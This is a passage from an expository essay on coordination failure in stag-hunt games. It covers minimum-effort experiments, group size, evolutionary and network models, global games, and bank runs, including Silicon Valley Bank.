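Playing many games changed how people played each one. Dal Bó and colleagues had 134 more participants play just one of the 16 games for all 15 rounds. About half played the game with T at 45 and S at 30, and the others played the game with T at 65 and S at 20. In both games, they chose stag considerably more often than participants who played all 16. The gap widened after the first rounds and lasted to the end. In the second game, where hare is risk-dominant, only 20 percent of those playing all 16 games chose stag in the last round. Among those who played only that game, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level.

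One possible reason is that 16 decisions are a lot to think about, and people under strain choose more cautiously. To test this, the researchers made the single games harder by adding three options between hare and stag. Participants behaved much as they had with two options. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one bigger table may not strain people in the same way as 16 separate tables.

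The games may also have influenced each other. In the first round, participants chose stag more often in a given game if the games next to it on the screen had larger basins. The estimate for the last round was too imprecise to tell whether this effect persisted. If people carry their caution from one game to the next, a single project's payoffs will not be enough to predict whether they cooperate in it. For example, two neighbours who would otherwise trust each other to mend a fence might not if they were in the middle of a riskier dispute.

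### Groups and the minimum-effort game

A larger group can fail to cooperate even when every pair within it would have succeeded. Economists study this with the minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses how much effort to put into a joint project. The lowest effort in the group determines what the project yields, so any effort above that minimum is wasted.

The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives a full account of it. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7. In every round a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. For three of the seven efforts,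 the earnings were:

| Your effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium. If everyone is at 4, going up to 5 costs a player 10 cents and earns nothing, while going down to 3 saves 10 cents but loses 20. There are seven such equilibria, and each is better for everyone than the one below it. The game is in effect a stag hunt with seven levels of commitment. An extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if all the others go at least as high, so it raises a player's expected earnings only if the chance of that is above one half.

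In the first round the students' choices varied widely. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and within ten rounds 72 percent of the students were choosing an effort of 1. They were then earning 70 cents a round when they could all have earned $1.30. In some sessions the experimenters announced everyone's choices instead of only the lowest, which seems to have made little difference.

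The students understood the game. Most of the groups went on to a second stage in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7, the highest effort, could never leave a player worse off. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. The experimenters then restored the cost of 10 cents. Although the students had just seen one another choose the highest effort, within five rounds 84 percent were choosing 1 again.

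Some of the same students also played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90 percent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, even though they had been through two collapses in the larger group. When they changed partners every round, their choices rose and fell without a clear trend, so small size alone does not explain the fixed pairs' success. A player who keeps choosing 7 may encourage a permanent partner to raise their effort, and both then benefit for the rest of the game. Crawford thinks students tried to influence others' later choices only in the fixed pairs. But the large groups also kept the same members from round to round, and their effort still collapsed.

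Other experimenters have seen the same collapse many times. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination failure in the laboratory, lists several replications with the same payoff table and 6 to 14 players. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six. Whether the groups were all male, all female or mixed made no significant difference.

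### Why numbers matter

Suppose a project needs all n players to cooperate, and you expect each of the other n − 1 to do so independently with probability p. The chance that a given two of them both cooperate is p × p, and the chance that all of them do is p to the power n − 1.

| Chance that each of the others cooperates | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players | 50 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 39% | 0.6% |
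| 95% | 95% | 81% | 63% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 91% | 61% |

Being 90 percent sure that a single partner will cooperate is more than enough to justify cooperating in most of the stag hunts described so far. If the project needs nine others and a player is 90 percent sure of each, it is more likely to fail than to succeed, and if it needs 49 others it is almost certain to fail.

In Van Huyck and colleagues' game, choosing a higher effort raises a player's expected earnings if there is a better than even chance that all the others will match it. A player with one partner needs to be just over 50 percent sure of that partner. In a group of five, the chance that all the others match is even only if each is 84 percent likely to do so. The figure rises to 93 percent in a group of ten, 95.5 percent in a group of sixteen and 98.6 percent in a group of fifty. The payoff table is the same for every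 group size, so the whole increase comes from the number of people who could choose a lower effort.

p will probably fall as the group grows, because the others can do this calculation too. Someone who would work hard with a single partner may hold back in a group of ten. If you expect the others to hold back, your estimate of p falls, and so does the chance that all of them will cooperate.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the others' choices tend to be similar. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the first round of van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, when the students had no shared experience. If only one person in ten chooses the lowest effort in that round, a player in a group with fifteen others has a 79 percent chance that at least one of them will choose it. After that, independence is no longer a reasonable assumption, because the announced minimum gives everyone the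 same reason to lower their effort.

The calculation also assumes that the project needs everyone. In later experiments, van Huyck and colleagues made earnings depend on the median effort, the middle choice when the group's choices are ranked. In a group of nine, one person who does very little cannot bring the median down to the lowest level. According to Crawford, with few exceptions these groups settled within five or ten rounds at their first-round median, even if a higher effort would have been better for everyone. They did not slide to the lowest effort. This fits the idea that group size does less harm when a project can do without some people. But Devetag and Ortmann point out that the payoffs differed in other ways too. The median game had steep penalties for choosing an effort far from the median, including outright losses, and these might have kept the group's choices close together.

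### How far the results carry over

Devetag and Ortmann think economists have overemphasized the early failures, and conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their survey describes experiments in which people coordinated better because the best equilibrium paid more or because effort cost less. In another experiment, players could choose among 101 levels of effort over twice as many rounds, and they gradually chose higher levels.

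Better payoffs do more for small groups than for large ones, however. If each unit of the lowest effort brought in 40 cents instead of 20, extra effort would be worthwhile with only a 25 percent chance that everyone else would match it. A player with one partner would need half as much confidence in that partner as before, but a player in a group of sixteen would still need 91 percent confidence in each of the others, down from 95.5 percent. The experiments that Devetag and Ortmann cite show that failure is avoidable. They cannot show how common failure is outside the laboratory, because that depends on how many real projects need everyone and how well they pay, and experimenters choose those conditions themselves.

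Playing more rounds might also help, since a player with many rounds left can accept a small early loss to lead the others towards choices that pay everyone more. Devetag and Ortmann report that Berninghaus and Ehrhart found in 1998 that groups coordinated better when they played more rounds. But these groups also had less money at stake in each round, which could have made them more willing to experiment.

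Experimenters in Copenhagen later varied the length of the game and the size of the stakes separately, with 78 groups of four playing a minimum-effort game. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50, and some played for payoffs five times as large as others did. Neither change made a noticeable difference. The best equilibrium was reached by 3 of the 38 groups that played the short game and 4 of the 40 that played the long one, or, divided by stakes, by 4 of the 36 low-stakes groups and 3 of the 42 high-stakes groups. Although the groups were small, an extra unit of effort returned only one and a half times its cost. To make that effort worthwhile, a player therefore had to be two-thirds sure that all three others would match it, which means being 87 percent sure of each.

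Participants in most of these experiments are strangers, while people who work on a real project often know each other. Groups whose members feel close to each other do much better in minimum-effort games. The main reason seems to be that they expect more effort from each other, not that they care more about each other's earnings.

Less is known about what people would do with large sums at stake. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the critical belief unchanged, so the theory gives no reason to expect higher stakes alone to make people bolder or more cautious. The Copenhagen result is consistent with this, but even there no one could earn more than about 80 cents in a round. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, a student could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours, and the fixed 60 cents per round meant that no one could lose money.

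People may be more cautious when a loss threatens their savings. Van Damme and Carlsson's bet, with $10,000 to win and $90,000 to lose, pays on average if you are more than 90 percent sure that the other person will cooperate. If you have $100,000 in all and your satisfaction rises with the logarithm of your wealth, a common way to model people who value each extra dollar less, you would have to be 96 percent sure for the bet to be worth taking. The same attitude to risk would hardly affect a choice over $35, so experiments with small payments cannot rule out greater caution when the stakes are high.

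## How populations settle on the worse outcome and stay there

In the experiments where people kept changing partners, some sessions that began with a mixture of choices ended with everyone hunting stag, and others with everyone hunting hare. Evolutionary game theorists can explain these shifts without assuming that anyone reasons about what the others believe. They suppose that people follow a simple rule, such as copying whoever did well or responding to what they saw last time, and work out how the whole population's choices change as a result.

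### Copying what pays

In the replicator dynamics, the most thoroughly studied of these models, an action gains followers when it earns more than the population's average and loses them when it earns less. Suppose that people meet at random and that a share x of them hunt stag. In the 4, 3, 0 hunt, a stag hunter then earns 4x on average and a hare hunter earns 3. The population's average is therefore 4x² + 3(1 − x), and a stag hunter's earnings differ from it by (1 − x)(4x − 3). Multiplying this by the share of stag hunters gives the rate at which that share changes:

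dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

The first two factors are positive as long as both actions are in use, so the direction of change depends on the sign of 4x − 3. The share of stag hunters falls when it is below three quarters and rises when it is above. This critical share is the same as the critical belief of a single hunter.

The table shows how two populations change when they start on opposite sides of this border, assuming that in each generation an action gains followers in proportion to its payoff.

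| Generation | Stag hunters, starting at 70% | Stag hunters, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 8 | 20% | 91% |
| 10 | under 1% | 94% |

In the first population, stag hunters initially earn 2.8 and hare hunters earn 3. Because the difference is small, the stag hunters' share falls only to 68.5 percent after one generation. But each stag hunter who switches to hare lowers the payoff for the remaining stag hunters, so the decline speeds up.

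A population settles faster when people choose the best reply to the last round instead of copying successful players, but the threshold between the two outcomes is the same. If 70 percent hunted stag last round, which is below the threshold, everyone who reconsiders now will pick hare.

Skyrms argues that a population can't get from hunting hare to hunting stag under the replicator dynamics. A few stag hunters among many hare hunters earn almost nothing, so the others don't copy them. The same holds for a wide range of other rules by which people adapt.

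### What rare errors do

Neither state would ever end if everyone followed the rule exactly. In 1993 the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob in one paper, and Peyton Young in another, added a small chance that a member departs from the rule. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of the work that followed, explains that these errors can represent slips, deliberate experiments, or newcomers who don't know the local habits.

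Take a population of 20 in which everyone plays everyone else, and members now and then switch to the best reply. Stag is the best reply if at least 15 of the other 19 hunt it, since its average payoff is then 4 × 15/19, or about 3.2, compared with about 2.9 if only 14 do. If all 20 are hunting hare, about 15 must switch to stag by mistake, before any switch back, to move the population to stag. If all 20 are hunting stag, five switching to hare by mistake are enough to move it to hare.

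Both routes lead to the same border, with 15 stag hunters and five hare hunters, where the outcome depends on who reconsiders first. A hare hunter would switch to stag because 15 others are hunting it, while a stag hunter would switch to hare because only 14 others are still hunting stag.

Errors are independent in this model, so the chance of so many in a single round is easy to calculate.

| Chance that a member errs in a round | Five or more of 20 err | Fifteen or more of 20 err |
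|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 round in 23 | 1 round in 100 billion |
| 5% | 1 round in 390 | 1 round in 3 million billion |
| 1% | 1 round in 730,000 | 1 round in 7 × 10²⁵ |

When errors become rarer, the population stays longer in both states, but its stays at hare lengthen far more. If the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the population takes about 30,000 times longer to leave stag and about 600 trillion times longer to leave hare. Even at 10 percent, it would hunt stag for only a few hundred rounds in every trillion. As the error rate approaches zero, so does the share of time the population spends at stag.

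A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not fall to zero as errors become rarer. In this population, only universal hare hunting is stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in a large enough population the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable, whether or not it is the better one. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, stag would be risk-dominant, the two counts would swap, and errors would move the population to stag hunting and keep it there.

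Young reaches the same result with players who know less. In each round, one person from each of several groups, such as buyers and sellers, plays against the others. Before choosing, they see only a sample of what people did in recent rounds.

### Neighbours on a circle

Most people deal with a few neighbours or colleagues, not with random members of a large population. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that errors still lead neighbours to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and much sooner than under random matching, so a small band of stag hunters may not survive even if it keeps to itself.

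Suppose the 20 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people beside them. All hunt stag until one switches to hare by mistake. His neighbour now has one partner hunting stag and one hunting hare, so hare is her better reply, and she switches too unless he switches back first. Each of the two now has a neighbour who hunts hare, so both keep hunting it. The stag hunters on either side of the pair are now in the position she was in, so hare hunting spreads around the whole circle.

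Stag cannot spread this way, because a hunter switches to stag only when both neighbours are hunting it. A row of stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters therefore shrinks from its ends. For the group to return to stag, ten of the 20 hunters, every second one around the circle, would have to choose stag by mistake at the same time. It takes one error to leave stag and ten to leave hare, compared with five and 15 when everyone plays everyone.

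The difference grows with the population. If 1,000 people all play one another, 250 must err at once to end the stag hunt. If they are arranged in a circle and play only their neighbours, one error can still end it, and at an error rate of 1 percent about ten people would err in every round. Skyrms concludes that cooperation in a small group of neighbours can collapse very quickly.

Laboratory evidence supports the prediction for the circle. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus had people repeatedly play a three-person game with a better equilibrium and a risk-dominant one. Fixed groups of three soon reached the better equilibrium. People who played with their neighbours around a circle ended up at the risk-dominant one, although they too had only two partners each. In a fixed group, your partners are also each other's partners, so cautious play can't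 spread in from outside. A later experiment, reported in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, confirmed the difference between fixed groups and circles, and found that the size of the neighbourhood on the circle had no effect in the long run.

The models are less accurate at predicting which other networks favour stag. In simulations, cooperation took hold more often on cliquish networks, where a person's contacts tend to know one another, than on random ones. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found no such advantage when people played the stag hunt. The simulated players simply chose the best reply to the last round, whereas the participants followed a different rule. When the researchers gave the simulated players that rule, the simulations matched the laboratory results.

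### A huntsman who seldom changes his mind

Skyrms adapts an example by Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts to describe a network in which stag hunting does better. A central huntsman hunts with each of the others in turn, and they hunt only with him. Everyone chooses the best reply to what their partners did last, but the huntsman revises his choice much less often than the others.

Suppose that all are hunting hare and the huntsman switches to stag by mistake. He is the only partner the others have, so in the next round each of them does best to hunt stag too. When he later reconsiders, they are all hunting stag, so he has no reason to switch back. A mistaken switch to hare spreads in the same way. Since one error is enough to move the population in either direction, it spends about half its time in each state.

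His slowness matters because a huntsman who revised every round would see that the others had been hunting hare and return to it just as they were switching to stag. Skyrms notes that without this slowness the population spends a smaller share of its time at stag, though still not a negligible one. Mistakes by the others have little effect, since the huntsman would abandon stag only if at least five of his 19 partners were hunting hare when he looked. The arrangement removes the advantage that hare has elsewhere without favouring cooperation, and it makes everyone's outcome depend on one person's mistakes.

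### Choosing one's partners

So far the hunters could not choose whom they met. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle (2000) let them choose in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*. Members choose partners at random at first, then more often choose those with whom they have done well. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the version with stag hunters and hare hunters. Each member attaches a weight to every other member and picks a partner with a probability proportional to that weight. After a meeting, the payoff is added to the weight.

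In a group of two stag hunters and two hare hunters, all weights start at 1, so a stag hunter has a one-in-three chance of picking the other stag hunter. After they share one stag, the weight on the other stag hunter rises to 5 and the chance to five in seven. After a second, the weight is 9 and the chance is nine in eleven. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing, so the weight on that hare hunter stays at 1. In the long run, stag hunters choose only each other.

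Hare hunters also end up choosing only one another, although they earn 3 from any partner. This is probably because being chosen also counts as a meeting. Stag hunters stop choosing hare hunters, but other hare hunters still do, and those extra meetings add to the weights between hare hunters.

Once the two kinds have separated, stag hunters earn 4 and hare hunters 3. What happens next depends on how members revise their actions:

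- If they occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and partnerships form faster than actions change, the hare hunters gradually convert to stag.
- If actions change faster than partnerships, the stag hunters give up before they have found each other. In between, early luck can decide the matter.
- If members reply to what their last partner did, nobody changes, and the group stays divided into two classes that never meet.

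Moving away can have the same effect as choosing partners. Weidenholzer describes a model by Jeffrey Ely in which people choose where to live as well as what to hunt. If everyone lives in one place and hunts hare, one person who moves to an empty place and hunts stag can draw all the others, because whoever joins him gets 4 instead of 3.

Limits on movement weaken this result. A theorem by A. W. Anwar implies that in the 4, 3, 0 game, if neither of two places can hold three quarters of the population, people in both end up hunting hare. With more room, people in one place hunt stag and those who can't get in hunt hare. A larger stag-hunting population takes more errors to upset, and fewer people remain outside to threaten it.

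A population can even find it easier to settle on stag when meeting others reduces its members' payoffs. In a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo, each approach to a partner reduces a member's payoff by a fixed amount, and members earn only from the approaches they make. If the reduction is 2.5, a hare hunter gains 0.5 from each partner, while a stag hunter gains 1.5 from each fellow stag hunter and ignores the rest. Stag is then the better choice once a third of the population hunts it, instead of three quarters when there is no reduction. With these payoffs, errors lead the population to stag if the reduction is between 2 and 3, and to hare if it is less than 2.

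A population may also split because its members differ in their attitude to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) gives a condition under which a polarised state, with one group at each action, is an equilibrium alongside the two uniform ones. For example, suppose the payoffs are in dollars, four fifths of the hunters care only about average earnings, and the rest value money by its square root. If only the first group hunts stag, a stag hunt succeeds about 80 percent of the time. That is enough for the first group, which needs 75 percent, but not for the second, which needs about 87 percent. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) uses the older method of comparing how hard it is to escape from each state, but with players who are sensitive to risk. Both results are consistent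 with the earlier analysis.

### Copying the lucky

Imitators can reach stag without choosing their partners if they copy results that depend on luck. Members in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original model also imitated, but they compared what each action had earned on average against the whole population. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996), each member played a single game with a random partner, and members then copied the action with the higher average earnings in that round.

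Suppose 20 people are hunting hare and two of them switch to stag by mistake. The chance that they meet each other is only one in 19, but if they do, both earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, and the others copy them. Two errors can therefore start a stag hunt, but ending one takes five. If five people switch to hare by mistake and each happens to meet a stag hunter, the average earnings of the 15 remaining stag hunters fall to 2.7, below the hare hunters' 3. As errors become rare, the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

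Stag wins here because imitators copy the successful pair without considering how hunting stag would have turned out with a typical partner. A best-replying member would notice that 18 of the 20 hunt hare and would hunt hare too, however well the other two had done.

Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that the result depends on the size of the population and on how members revise. In a group of four with these payoffs, one member hunting hare by mistake is enough to end the stag hunt, so hare is stochastically stable. Hare also prevails in very large populations if only one member revises at a time and the error rate is low but fixed. Two stag hunters who happen to be paired can then convert at most one person before new pairs are drawn at random. With many pairs in each round, average payoffs also stay close to their expected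 values, so stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only when they make up more than about three quarters of the population.

Imitators must also be able to see the people worth copying. If three stag hunters stand side by side among hare hunters on the circle, where each hunter plays with two neighbours, the middle one earns 8 from his two games, the outer two earn 4 each, and every hare hunter earns 6. A hare hunter next to the group sees only an outer stag hunter, who earns less than he does, so he stays with the hare. If he could see one place further, he would see the middle hunter's 8 and switch. Weidenholzer and Carlos Alós-Ferrer proved that with this extra information stag can eventually spread round the whole circle, whereas hare does so when hunters choose best replies.

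### Where the errors come from

All these counts treat an error as equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that this is hard to justify if errors represent experiments. People hunting stag together already earn the most the game offers, so they have little reason to experiment, while people stuck at hare might experiment in the hope of earning more.

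If error rates differ in this way, counting the errors needed to leave each state is not enough to tell which state is usual, because five very unlikely errors can be less probable than 15 more likely ones. In the population of 20, suppose that members err one time in ten on the hare side of the border. Stag becomes the usual state if they err less than about one time in 1,000 on the stag side. If the rate at hare is one in 100, the rate at stag must be below one in a million. In general, the rate at stag must be smaller than the cube of the rate at hare, because leaving hare takes three times as many errors.

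The required difference in error rates is large. If people err half as often at stag as at hare, five simultaneous errors become about 32 times less likely, but hare still wins as both rates approach zero. Bergin and Lipman accept that a fixed ratio between the rates leaves the original result intact. They prove that without some restriction on how error rates vary, suitable rates can support any long-run outcome that was possible without errors. They argue that a theorist who predicts hare therefore needs to explain what errors are and why people make them, but they do not claim that errors really are rarer at stag.

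The objection is weaker when people interact only with their neighbours on a circle. One error is then enough to leave stag, however many people there are, while leaving hare takes errors by half the population. Weidenholzer reports that In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Ákos Valentinyi used this difference to show that hare remains the long-run outcome under such variations in error rates if the circle is large enough. With 20 hunters and an error rate at stag equal to the cube of the rate at hare, one error at stag is as unlikely as three at hare, but still far more likely than the ten needed to leave hare.

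### Whether anyone would live to see it

A long-run prediction has little practical value if the population takes too long to reach the predicted state. At an error rate of 1 percent, 20 people who all play one another would hunt stag for about 730,000 rounds before errors made them stop. Among 1,000 such people, 250 would have to err in the same round, and even at an error rate of 5 percent the chance of that in any given round is less than one in 10⁹⁰. Ellison concludes that history largely determines what people do in large populations of this kind, so they stay in whichever state they reached first.

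Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised the problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard its layout as inefficient, but it has so many users that people switching independently could not replace it in any reasonable time. Likewise, a large population that has settled on stag is unlikely to leave it in any reasonable time through independent individual changes. Stochastic stability is a poor forecast for such populations. The three-quarters border in the replicator dynamics is more informative because it shows which state a given starting point leads to.

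Stochastic stability matters more where the wait is short, as it is in small groups, among neighbours arranged in a circle, and where errors are common. The wait can also be much shorter than these figures if errors are not independent, as when a drought or a rumour makes many people change their behaviour in the same week. In the population of 20, an event that moves five people from stag to hare is enough to end the stag hunt, but starting one when everyone hunts hare requires an event that moves 15.

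## How private information and missing common knowledge undo cooperation

The people in these populations all know what a stag is worth. In real projects, each person has to estimate whether cooperation would be worthwhile and cannot see the others' estimates. Cooperation can then fail even when everyone privately thinks it would be worthwhile, because no one can be sure enough that the others think so too.

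### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave an extreme example in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which can be retold as a hunt. Two hunters live apart. Each day there is a stag in the forest with probability 0.49, a figure from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If there is a stag, the payoffs are the usual 4, 3 and 0. If there isn't, a hunter who goes out for stag gets 0 and one who hunts hare still gets 3.

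Only the first hunter can see the forest. When he sees a stag, his computer automatically e-mails the second hunter. Her computer confirms that the message arrived, his confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. Each hunter can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

Suppose the second hunter has received no message. Either there is no stag (probability 0.51), or there is one and the first message was lost (probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is therefore 99 percent sure that there is no stag, and hunts hare.

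Suppose the first hunter has seen a stag but received no confirmation. Either his message was lost, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and her confirmation was lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. He therefore thinks the chance that she has heard nothing and is hunting hare is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50.25 percent. He needs to be three-quarters sure that she will hunt stag before he does, so he hunts hare too.

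If she did receive his message but got no reply to her confirmation, she faces the same calculation. Her confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than his reply. If it was lost, he is hunting hare for the reason just given, so she hunts hare too. The same reasoning applies to every later message. Both hunters therefore hunt hare even though their computers exchange about a hundred messages on average before one is lost.

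The two hunters lack common knowledge that there is a stag. When the first message arrives, both know about the stag. When the confirmation arrives, he knows that she knows, and when his next message arrives, she knows that he knows this. Each message adds a layer, but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so no finite number of messages can produce it. If the two had stood side by side as the stag walked past, they would have had common knowledge at once, because each would have seen the other see it. Hunting stag together would then have been an equilibrium, though so would hunting hare.

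The argument works only because hare is risk-dominant. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, the first hunter would need only a one-in-four chance that the second would join him to hunt stag. The 49.75 percent chance that his message arrived would be enough, and both could hunt stag once the message arrived.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players. Two people with fifty confirmations on their screens still seem unlikely to stay at home, since each would have to follow fifty steps of reasoning and trust the other to do the same. But a related argument reaches a similar conclusion without messages, and people can act as it predicts by following a much simpler rule.

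### A small error about what cooperation pays

In a global game, the players are unsure of the payoffs, and each makes a private estimate with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a simple case from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), two people decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays x if both invest and x − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays 0.

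If both players know x exactly, each should invest when x is above 1 and not invest when x is below 0, whatever the other does. When x is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt, and it is an equilibrium for both to invest or for neither to invest.

Now suppose that each person sees only a private reading of x, and that before the readings every value of x is equally likely. Given one person's reading, the other's is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neither will invest if their own reading is below 0, and each knows this about the other. Someone whose reading is 0.05 expects the project to pay 0.05 if both invest. But there is a 31 percent chance that the other person's reading is below 0, so investing would lose 0.26 on average even if the other invested at every reading above 0. The same calculation rules out investing at any reading below about 0.12.

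Once both know that neither will invest below 0.12, someone with a reading just above 0.12 has the same worry, so the limit rises again. The same argument works in the other direction, starting from readings above 1, at which everyone invests.

| Step of the argument | No one invests below | Everyone invests above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
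| 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The two limits meet at one half. A person whose reading is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other person's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so that the other is equally likely to invest or not. The expected payoff from investing is then x − ½, which is zero when x is one half. Investing also becomes risk-dominant at this value. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that as the errors shrink, the same reasoning leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games generally.

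The cut-off stays at one half however small the errors are. Suppose that no reading is wrong by more than 0.01 and yours is 0.4. You know that x is at least 0.39, so investing together would certainly pay. The other person's reading is at least 0.38, so you know that she knows x is at least 0.37. Each further layer of knowledge about what the other knows lowers the guaranteed value of x by 0.02. It is still positive at the twentieth layer but negative at the twenty-first, so the two of you lack common knowledge that investing together would pay. Both readings are below the cut-off, so neither of you invests, and each forgoes about 0.4.

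Few people could carry out this reasoning, but Morris and Shin show that they don't have to. In a version with very many players, the payoff from investing is x − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. Players reach the same decision if they assume that this share is equally likely to be anything from zero to one and choose the action with the best average payoff. The assumption is correct for a player exactly at the cut-off, who has no idea how their reading ranks among the others. It is wrong for everyone else, but still leads them to the right choice.

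### Why a sound bank can fail

Bank runs are the best-known application of this theory. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains how a run can destroy a sound bank, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version.

A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in a project that doubles it after two years but returns only the original sum if the bank ends it after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after the first year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank lets each depositor either withdraw $1.28 after one year or wait and share what remains after two. If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank pays out $32. The other $68 doubles to $136, and each of the 75 who waited gets about $1.81.

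The depositors prefer this to investing on their own, which would give them $1 after one year or $2 after two. They accept a little less if they can wait, in exchange for more if they can't. But all hundred depositors could ask for their money after a year, and the bank would then owe them a total of $128 when its investments are worth $100.

| Number who withdraw after one year | Payment to each person who waits |
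|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

A depositor who can wait does better by waiting as long as no more than 56 people withdraw. If she expects more than that, she should withdraw too. This creates two equilibria. In one, only the 25 withdraw. The other is worse for the depositors than if the bank had never existed: everybody rushes to withdraw, the first 78 in line get $1.28 each, and almost all the rest get nothing.

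For the 75 who can wait, this is close to a threshold game in which cooperation can succeed without 31 of them. Unlike in the other stag hunts, the incentive to withdraw is greatest when the bank is just about to run out of money. If even more people run, a place in line is worth less because it may be too far back to get paid.

Almost anything could start a bank run, as long as all the depositors see it. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that a bank is in trouble. A depositor who knows the story is false may still withdraw because she expects others to act on it. Diamond says it made sense for banks to have large lobbies for the same reason, so that passers-by would not see a line in the street and take it for a run.

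### How a weak bank invites a panic

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur or how likely a run is. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, turn it into a global game by making the bank's investment risky and giving each depositor a private estimate of its prospects. If the prospects are bad enough, depositors withdraw even if they expect everyone else who can wait to leave their money in. They also assume that if the prospects are good enough, nobody who can wait withdraws. The reasoning again works inwards from these two extremes to a single cut-off, although it required a new proof because a place in the line loses value as the line grows.

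A numerical example shows how large a part panic can play. Suppose the project pays four times the deposit after two years with some probability and otherwise pays nothing, while the bank can recover the original sum after one year. A quarter of the depositors need their money early. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that depositors care only about their average earnings and that their errors are very small. A depositor at the cut-off then treats every number of withdrawals between 25 and 100 as equally likely.

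| Promised payment after one year | Withdrawing is best even if the others wait when the chance of success is below | Depositors actually run when the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 25% | 25% |
| $1.10 | 28% | 40% |
| $1.28 | 35% | 69% |

If the bank promises $1.28, a run is a reasonable response to a bad investment when the bank's project has a 30 percent chance of success. At 60 percent, a run is a panic, since the depositors who could wait would do better if they all waited. Even this panic depends on the project's chance of success, because it happens only when that chance is below 69 percent. Goldstein and Pauzner use this to reconcile the view that runs follow bad economic news with the view that they result from a failure of coordination.

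A bank that promises a higher payment for early withdrawals better protects people who need cash, but it leaves less for those who wait and makes them more worried that others will withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should offer less of this protection than Diamond and Dybvig's best case suggests. Their result also means that observers can't tell a panic from a justified run merely by checking whether the bank had problems beforehand, because it had problems in both cases.

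### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mostly technology companies and their investors, had problems. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the bank's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the deposits were uninsured, and the bank invested them mainly in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and deposits began to leave. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) adds that the bank had removed its protection against rising rates.

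On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities and planned to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after that. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. PBS reported the review's finding that social media had helped the run happen in hours, when the runs of 2008 had taken days.

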